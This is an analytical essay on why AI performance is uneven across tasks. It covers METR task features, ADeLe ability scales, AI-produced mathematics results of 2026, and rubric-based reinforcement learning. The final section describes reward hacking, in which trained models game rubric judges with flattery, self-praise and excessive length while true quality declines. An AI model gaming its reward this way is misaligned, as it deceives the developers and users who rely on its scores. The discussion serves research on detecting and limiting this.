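Astra's pilot study may have gone wrong for several reasons. No program was there to reject a bad design, developers may rarely train models to design studies, and noticing the flaw takes some common sense. If we knew which features of a task usually cause trouble, we could predict where AI will do badly without testing it on every task. The feature people blame most often is that the result is hard to check.

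### A test on software tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI agents do best at software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and don't need many new ideas. Agents also do better on MirrorCode, a set of software tasks, than on METR's own tasks. METR speculates that this is because MirrorCode's precise specifications give agents something to check their work against, because AI companies already train models on similar tasks, or both.

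In 2026 another researcher looked for such effects in the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 explored the files and tools for each task, then graded the task on about 25 features, nearly always with a yes or a no. Some features concerned checking, such as whether an agent could get its exact score with little effort and any number of times. Others included whether the agent could improve its solution in small steps, whether the task resembled those in a model's training, and whether it required an original idea.

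Longer tasks are usually harder for AI, so the researcher first allowed for length. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

predicted success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a human expert, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on a two-hour task. A model that succeeds only 60% of the time finds the task 20 percentage points harder than its length suggests.

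The researcher averaged these differences over four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and compared them with the features. The three features that had seemed most promising in advance had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In a wider set, the only feature associated with tasks being easier for AI was that an agent could solve them by combining approaches it already knew. That result was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. No feature that involved checking had a clear effect.

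### Why this was a weak test of checkability

The researcher still believes that AI's performance is uneven, even within METR's tasks, and suggests several ways the analysis could have missed the cause. GPT-5.4's grades may have been inaccurate, and a yes-or-no grade is a crude measure of how much originality a task needs. METR's estimates of human working time are imperfect. A model that cheats also scores zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly.

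The most important limitation is that METR can grade every one of these tasks automatically. The set therefore excludes the work that is hardest to check. Suppose the correlation between ease of checking and AI success were r across all the work people do, and METR's tasks had only a fraction u of the usual spread in ease of checking. The correlation within METR's tasks would then be about

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

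If r is 0.6 and u is 0.3, this comes to 0.22. A strong relationship would look weak, and noisy grades would make it look weaker still.

The analysis also covered whether an agent could check its work during the task. The theory that checking drives progress is mainly about whether developers can grade attempts at similar tasks during training. They can always do this for METR's tasks, so the theory predicts no difference between the tasks on this basis, and a null result is not evidence against it.

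After reading many records of agents at work, the researcher guesses that performance on software tasks depends most on how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its solution in small steps. The researcher thinks both are connected to models' difficulty in coming up with new approaches. The statistics neither confirmed nor refuted this guess, but because of them the researcher is moderately convinced that no simple property of a task explains why performance is uneven.

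### Rating what a task demands

Another approach is to rate how much a task demands of many abilities, instead of looking for a single feature that predicts failure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Nature published the paper in April 2026.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

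Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can meet a demand at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. This makes levels roughly comparable across scales, so a 4 in social science is about as demanding as a 4 in mathematics.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

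The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike a percentage score, this number should stay about the same if someone adds harder questions to the test. It also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the general factors from earlier analyses. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis will miss an ability that every model of a generation has, or that every one lacks, because such an ability explains none of the differences between the models. If all frontier models were equally poor at judging research plans, a general factor would not reveal it.

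Ratings of this kind also make mathematics scores easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues rated the competition problems in MATH500, which Yin and colleagues used in their training experiments, and found that most require only level 2 or 3 reasoning. In OlymMATH, a benchmark of Olympiad-style problems, the easier half is mostly around level 3 and the harder half is mostly at level 4. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on the easier half and 13.3% on the harder half. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this kind of finding as resolving a long-running dispute over whether AI can reason, since the two sides were often citing tests at different levels.

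### Comparing a profile with a task

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, attempting a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because it is two levels short on the second scale, even though it exceeds the other three demands.

One of their formulas turns such a comparison into a number. For each scale, with ability a and demand d, it calculates

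1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

The four scales give 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. One version of the formula combines them with a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. The result is 52%. If the task demanded only 2 on the second scale, the result would be 74%.

The formula correctly ranks the harder task below the easier one, but 52% is far too high for a task the system will probably fail. In tests, the geometric mean's estimates were off by about 21 percentage points on average. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a statistical model for each AI system, using the ratings of past questions and whether the system had answered them correctly. These models' estimates were off by about one percentage point on familiar tasks.

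### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC. This is the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Using a model's average score as the prediction also gives 0.5, because it assigns the same probability to every question. A mathematics score used in the same way could help us choose between models, but not predict which tasks a given model will fail.

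| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratings of length, unusualness and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| All the ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

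The full set of ratings gave the best predictions on unfamiliar material, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an AI system with a new kind of work. But its lead over a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o shrank from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, so the single rating was a fairly good substitute for the detailed profile.

The decline was also steeper for models that reason at length. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. A model that answers nearly everything correctly provides few failures to learn from. Today's frontier models also reason at length and are much stronger than o1, so the current set of questions would probably predict their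 failures less well.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims its method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's performance on new questions from familiar tasks, so it doesn't mean that 88% of predictions about unfamiliar tasks were right.

Every question in the study has a right answer, so checkability can't explain why models did well on some and badly on others. Much of AI's unevenness must come from what the tasks require, though checkability may explain a further gap between these questions and work that has no right answer.

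### How much judgement the scales cover

Several of the 18 scales sound relevant to judgement, including those for critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and working out what other people believe and want. A model could rate an open-ended task on all of them. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the scales, a demand profile describes what a fully competent solver needs "to produce a correct answer", but a task such as devising a strategy or writing a philosophical essay may have no correct answer.

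Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with several valid answers or no objective truth so that a program could do the grading. They then had GPT-4o rate how objective each remaining question was and removed those with the lowest rating. They also dropped about 12% of the questions because two AI graders disagreed about the answers. These precautions are sensible for a study of this kind, but each makes the results less informative about open-ended work.

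Models that reason at length did better than other models at logic and mathematics, and also at understanding other minds. Even a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitating a stronger one showed this advantage. On the face of it, this supports the idea that practice in long reasoning improves abilities that seem remote from mathematics.

However, the result depends on only about 300 questions, and some of them may measure logic. One multiple-choice question, which both the human raters and GPT-4o put at level 5 for social understanding, is about a celebrity facing gossip. People will believe the gossip if she stays silent, but it will spread further if she denies it. The question asks which conclusion must follow. Someone could deduce the correct answer without knowing how to advise her.

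Abilities on the knowledge scales, by contrast, depended mostly on a model's size, and reasoning at length helped much less. This agrees with the training experiments, in which practice in mathematics barely improved scores in medicine and law.

### Humans on the same scales

The ADeLe results compare models with tasks but include no human test-takers. Other researchers added human scores to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that a single scale no longer worked, because one number can't place humans above models on one test and below them on another. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

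The researchers therefore gave each model and each group of humans four abilities. A benchmark has a weight for each ability, a difficulty b, and a score g that guessing would earn. If W is the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities, then

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(W − b))).

This formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, as in the ADeLe example, but could not get it to converge on a solution.

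They named the four axes after the benchmarks most closely associated with each, and placed nine groups of humans on them, from average people to committees of experts. Their results are from the end of August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, FrontierMath | Above every group |
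| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on recent models |

FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index are associated with different axes. On this analysis, mathematics belongs with work where AI has already passed people, and paid projects with work where it was still catching up. This fits Astra's results, since it set a record in mathematics but got only an average score on freelance work.

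But the axes are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis gave different axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models still scored lower than average people on fluid intelligence and were close to passing every human group on the agentic axis.

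The scientific axis may also partly measure memory. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on it, including models that could not have done research. Even experts remember only part of their field, so a model trained on all of it has a large advantage on these tests. FrontierMath's place on the axis shows that its scores tend to rise with scores in chemistry and biology, but not that proving theorems and recalling facts are the same ability.

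### What a mathematics score adds to a profile

Once we know a model's ADeLe profile, an ordinary mathematics score should add little, because it mostly reflects logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, each of which has its own ADeLe scale. These are also only part of what predicts success. When Zhou and colleagues measured how much each of the 19 ratings contributed to their predictions, the demand for knowing what one does and doesn't know came first, knowledge of formal sciences third and quantitative reasoning 11th.

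Research mathematics is an exception, because it goes beyond the top of the current scales. Few questions were at level 5, and the best models often answered them correctly, so the profile of a 2026 model would be imprecise at the upper end. A result such as the Riemann proof shows that a system can do things these questions can't measure. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10, which would let a profile capture more of this ability. Even a precise measurement at the top of the mathematical scales would not show a model's level on the others.

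No one has yet tested whether a profile predicts success on tasks that have no right answer, though such a test seems feasible. Researchers could rate the philosophical arguments in LMCA on the 18 scales, measure current models' abilities on questions that have right answers, and predict how closely each model would agree with the experts. If the models did about as well as predicted, the difficulty of open-ended tasks would come from the abilities they demand, and the lack of a right answer would matter little. If the models consistently did worse, something the scales don't measure would be making these tasks hard for AI, and we would first suspect the difficulty of checking answers.

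## Judgement within mathematics: choosing problems and building theories

Philosophical arguments and proofs differ in subject as well as in how easily anyone can check them, so a model might do better at proofs simply because it has more knowledge of mathematics than of philosophy. Comparing tasks within mathematics is fairer, because mathematics also includes open-ended work. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians decide which questions matter, frame definitions, build theories and explain results to one another. If skill at proof comes with judgement, models that settle famous conjectures should also be good at this open-ended work.

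### What kinds of mathematics suit models

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a research group on automatic theorem proving, looked for a pattern in what models had solved by early August 2026. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) starts from a popular explanation, that models are especially good at finding counterexamples. Nearly all their most famous results up to then had been counterexamples, including the one that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

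Gowers rejects this explanation, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. One of OpenAI's August results concerned networks in which every two points are linked in one of k colours. The model proved that the size of the largest such network without a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in k. Mathematicians who had expected exponential growth saw this as a counterexample. Gowers had once worked on the problem from the other direction, so he saw it as an example of something he had weakly expected.

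Nearly all mathematics also involves searching for an object with the right properties. For instance, someone proving a theorem by induction may have to find a stronger statement that makes the induction work. Being good at such searches would therefore help with every kind of proof.

Gowers's account leaves models with two strengths. They know an enormous amount of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many approaches that fail. They should therefore do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none especially new, until one works. Mathematicians often find counterexamples this way, by going through standard objects or by picking an object at random and showing that it probably has the right properties. Experts' reactions give some support to this idea. Gowers describes people who were amazed that a model had solved a problem, then looked more closely and decided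 that a suitable expert could have found the argument with a small hint.

### A nose for progress

Other ways of finding an example take more judgement. One can start with a guess that fails, work out why and keep adjusting it, but this helps only if one can tell whether the adjustments are bringing it closer to working. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" and suspects that people are still better at it. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often gave him approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies would also include claims to have reduced his question to a much narrower one. These were encouraging at first, but not after five of them had brought no obvious progress.

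Speed can make up for poor judgement, but only up to a point. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a mathematician has to follow up two options at each step. That makes 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. A model with slightly worse judgement that follows up three options has 3²⁰ paths, about 3.5 billion, so it has to work some 3,300 times faster to finish at the same time. A computer may well manage that, but for a 40-step proof it would have to work 11 million times faster. Gowers therefore expects people to keep their advantage longest on problems where the search is deep and has many branches.

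He doubts that training automatically teaches a model to choose promising paths, because published proofs leave out their authors' wrong turns and a model that can explore thousands of paths gains less from choosing well. As one remedy, he suggests penalising a model during training for the dead ends it explores. He still thinks models will probably acquire this ability soon, and would be confident that they had if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution used a method completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and many other mathematicians then adopted it.

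His evidence for the weak nose is one mathematician's experience with a model that OpenAI replaced a month later.

### Four thousand problems

Gowers also reasoned that models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because at their speed they would be producing a flood of results. One came eight weeks later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the whole list.

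OpenAI had not said how many problems it attempted in producing its ten August results. Understanding AI published a guess at the time that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. The October rate is higher, though well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate depends heavily on which problems are on the list, since some of the other 3,600 may be far too hard for anyone to solve.

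The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for every problem on which the model made progress. A mathematician who picks the wrong problem can lose years, but OpenAI could try every problem on the list and discard nine attempts in ten. Neither the company nor the model therefore needed much ability to judge which problems were ready to be solved, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by taste.

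Only 78 of the release's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found nearly the same share in a wider count. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The two counts overlap, and Gowers's point that the category is slippery applies to both, but they support his view that models have no special affinity for counterexamples. They don't show whether models work by trying lots of ideas, because that can produce a general proof too.

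Of the 100 most-discussed problems, djbinder counts 32 that were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, so it measures how much mathematicians care about it, but it covers only questions they had already asked.

### Whether the solutions are creative

In January 2026 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". He estimated that the open problems they had solved were about as hard as easy or medium-difficulty Mathematical Olympiad questions. He thought they might settle some mildly interesting conjectures within a year, and that they had arguably already begun to.

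This was far too cautious as a guide to the rest of the year. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reports that in May the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. The October results went much further. One is that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously rule out only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as writing that "no one ever imagined" anyone would prove this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

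Whether Litt was wrong about creativity depends on what the word means, and he gave a useful account of it in the same interview. He sees a continuum between applying a well-known technique and inventing a new one, because a new technique may just be a hundred known things put together in the right way. He wasn't sure whether mathematicians need anything more than time to do this. He also warned against judging a proof's difficulty after someone has found it, since nearly any proof can look easy then. That warning applies to the experts in Gowers's post who were amazed at first and then less so.

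The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example near the inventive end of this continuum. One of Sauer's favourite tricks is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A person devised the trick, but recognising that it would work on both problems took more than looking it up.

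The zeta result is similar. The paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Aaronson (2026) is more generous in *The Mathocalypse*, where he expects that if mathematicians came to understand the clever new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them.

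Models can now combine known ideas in ways that impress the people who invented those ideas. This goes beyond what Tsvi Benson-Tilsen meant by chewing through algebra, but a model that combines ideas well could still be bad at choosing what to study.

### What solving problems is for

Many mathematicians think the results measure the wrong thing. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists from 11 September, calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the insight, often for years, until students could follow it in a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground instead of producing new ideas.

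They object to what AI companies aim at, and they don't claim that models lack judgement. But their argument explains why proofs are weaker evidence of judgement in AI systems than in people. Solving a famous problem is a good sign of insight as long as insight is the only way to solve it. The sign is less reliable if a system can succeed by trying a huge number of ideas, just as a mathematics test is a less reliable measure of general ability for a student who has had a lot of coaching. The Riemann proof is the most extreme case so far, since mathematicians had the answer before any of them understood why it was true.

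Not everyone agrees that understanding comes first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to understand things so that they can solve problems to those who solve problems so that they can understand things. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he is himself one of those whose priorities might seem wrong by the letter's standard. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) argues that the profession doesn't put understanding first in practice, because it has not nurtured its students and ideas with the care that the medallists describe.

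Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise require many mathematicians working together.

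Gowers and the 25 Fields medallists disagree about what mathematics is for. This matters for training as well as for the profession, because a developer can't write down a score for doing mathematics well without an agreed purpose to measure it against.

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and the DeepMind Institute, contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist model", progress means working through the major problems that people have fairly recently put on a list. In the "generative encounter model", mathematics is always unfinished, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. AI has plainly made great progress under the first model. There is no agreed answer to whether it has under the second, so mathematical progress there becomes an open-ended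 task in the strict sense.

The two standards may be harder to separate than this suggests. The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) that people can't just ask for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because nobody who lacks crucial understanding can work out what they need to know. If Cohn is right, asking good questions is a sign of understanding and would be a better test of a model than another proof.

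### Questions and concepts from AI

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* presents an early example of a language model doing this kind of work. The model came up with a new concept in algebra, a kind of "cohesive" ideal (an ideal is a special subset of a number system). People guided the model and picked out its better suggestions, so some of the judgement was theirs. Benson-Tilsen's later doubts about using new concepts as a test apply here too.

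The post gave a 95% chance that by 2030 a reasonable journal would publish a paper on a topic that an AI had chosen, with proofs written mainly by people. The best-known work of 2026 was almost the reverse, with people choosing the topics and AI writing the proofs. We would expect this if checking drives progress, because a program can check a proof but cannot check whether a topic is worth studying. However, it also reflects what companies asked their models to do. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 questions to answer, so the results do not show whether it could have come up with better ones.

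AI models have ranked open problems in mathematics by importance. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the top 500, and the October papers apparently settle 90 of them. A sensible ranking of famous problems is weak evidence of taste, because a model can learn from its training data which problems mathematicians talk about. Ranking questions that nobody has discussed yet would be a much harder test.

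The evidence is better on choosing a direction within a problem. One October paper deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether an algorithm can decide, for any equation such as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. A suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers from among the fractions would have let them extend the result to fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula and relies instead on two other new results from the same release. Giving up the approach on which people had got stuck is the sort of decision that Gowers thought would need a good nose. But the model may also have tried thousands of routes and found the one that happened to work. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI published only a compressed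 summary of the model's attempts for ten of the proofs.

The new sieve may be a useful concept in its own right. At least one later paper builds on the zeta result, as do four others in the October release, although those also came from OpenAI's model.

In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributes much of AI's success to the definitions, mature theories and textbooks that mathematicians have built up over centuries. Such preparation can make a valuable theorem easy to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a result whose proof felt so obvious that he added it to his slides on the morning of a talk. He never wrote it up, but he considers it his best theorem. It would earn hardly any credit on a benchmark that rewards difficult proofs.

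### A missing ability or a missing measure

Poor judgement about which approaches are making progress looks like a missing ability. Developers can measure it by checking whether a model finds a proof and counting the dead ends along the way. So if ChatGPT 5.6 Pro still pursued too many hopeless approaches, the difficulty of scoring can't be the reason. Developers may have had little incentive to fix the problem while computing power could make up for it. The October results suggest that models have since improved or that they search on a larger scale, but it is hard to tell which without seeing the failed attempts.

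The lack of a measure explains more of what we have seen in choosing questions and building theories. Even the benchmarks of unsolved problems leave such work out. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI chose problems for which a program could check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their 668 places. No one has found one yet, but a program can check a candidate by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. No one could write a similar program to check whether a definition opens up a new field.

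Without a measure of how well models ask questions, developers can't easily train them to ask good ones, and outsiders can't tell how good they already are. The theorems of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of whether models have this kind of judgement. For now, I would put more weight on the missing measure, mainly because the famous results came from exercises in which people had already chosen the problems.

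Leech and colleagues offer a rough measure, assessing the leading October results by significance, originality, practical use and whether they enable further work. The zeta result shows why one score would not be enough. They call its significance unprecedented, but quote a commenter who found "nothing much" original in it.

Researchers could test the choice of questions in a similar way. They could ask a model and a group of mathematicians to propose questions in the same field, then show experts an unlabeled question from each source and ask which they prefer. If the experts had no real preference, they would pick the model's question about half the time, and in 200 independent comparisons a share above 57% or below 43% would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experts might just favor questions that resemble their own, so it would be better to see which questions prove fruitful, but that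 could take decades. A quicker version would use a model trained only on mathematics published before, say, 1950. Researchers could then compare the questions it proposed with the ones that turned out to matter.

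## Training on work that only people can judge, and the case of alignment research

If developers had a reliable way to score research questions, essays, business plans or legal advice, they could train models on such work directly, and the gap between performance on this work and on mathematics might close, whatever its cause. Reward models already partly meet this need. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, they improved a small model's conversation far more than a mathematics verifier did. But a reward model gives one number and no reasons, so developers now often use written criteria instead.

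### How a rubric becomes a reward

An expert or a model first writes a rubric for a request and gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for faults. The model in training then writes several answers. Another model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

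reward = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights),

ignoring the minus signs.

As an invented example, suppose the owner of a café that loses money on weekday afternoons asks what to do:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes at least three changes | 3 | No | Yes |
| Estimates the cost of what it proposes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to tell whether it worked | 2 | Yes | Yes |
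| Recommends something illegal | −3 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

Answer A calculates that the café's afternoon sales don't cover wages and recommends closing at two. Answer B recommends live jazz, a second espresso machine and a loyalty app, with made-up costs. Following B's advice could put the café out of business, but B gets full marks, a score of 1. If A scores 0.7 and two other answers score 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so training makes B more likely and leaves A about as likely as before.

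Adding a criterion about whether the café should open in the afternoon at all would fix this rubric, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and then do the same for thousands of other requests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely fails to track some standard of quality. But the standard that people actually care about may not be one that the list misses.

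The survey's practical evidence is more worrying. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. The model-written rubrics tended to reward format and length and leave out whether a plan was feasible, the same mistake as in the café example. On a test of judging answers, carelessly generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

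### Training a model on its own judgement

A model that can't write a good story may still recognise one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had small models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A much stronger model usually preferred the chosen story to a single attempt, and the advantage grew when there were more stories to choose from.

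The researchers turned this knowledge into a reward. A frozen copy of the model compares stories two at a time on each criterion, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had picked the trained model's story at random 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were probably responding to real differences in quality. An AI judge preferred the model trained with the new method to the original in 73.9% of comparisons, and the model trained with an ordinary fixed rubric to the original in 57.5%.

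This is good evidence that training can improve subjective work without human grades for each answer. But people still wrote the criteria, and the main model had only 4 billion parameters. Training raised its win rate against an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to 27.9%, which still left it well behind. The method helped larger models more, at least up to 14 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it would make a frontier model write better than the best human writers.

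### When the score rises and quality falls

Motwani and colleagues add criteria gradually because training on one for too long makes the stories worse overall. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving by that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the score only approximates quality. Beyond some point, further training raises the score by making the work worse.

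A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training makes a model better both at the substance of its answers and at using tricks that impress the judge. Substance gets harder to improve, so each 100 steps of training add half as much as the previous 100, while tricks add three points every 100 steps. Each point of tricks makes an answer one point worse for the reader.

| Steps | Substance | Tricks | Judge's score (sum) | True quality (difference) |
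|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 300 | 14 | 9 | 23 | 5 |
| 400 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 3 |

A developer who sees only the judge's score has no reason to stop training at 200 steps. The tricks that raise the score can be quite ordinary. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length.

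*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having two models grade the same answers throughout training: a cheap judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On hard medical questions, the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Greater strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the cheap judge's rose.

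Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no trick works every time. Ignoring about half of them raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and by two points in medicine. The best scores at any point in training hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline.

A developer could also stop training at the peak, but identifying the peak requires a better judge than the one used in training. That is easy to arrange when the training judge is a cheap model, but much harder when it is already the best available, as it would be for work at the limit of what experts can assess.

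### A good judge with a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found that better judges only partly solve the problem. With a weak judge, the share of medical criteria that the judge newly credited but a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But even the model that trained with the strong judge seems to have got worse. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something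 out. Rubrics are easier to write this way, because nobody can list everything that could be wrong with an answer.

The panel consists of AI models, whose judgments may differ from a doctor's, but a difference in taste does not easily explain a fall in factual correctness. The finding is also a reason for caution about another result for Rubric Curriculum RL, a 14.6% improvement on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards the presence of content. The human comparison of stories is therefore better evidence that the method improves quality.

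Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

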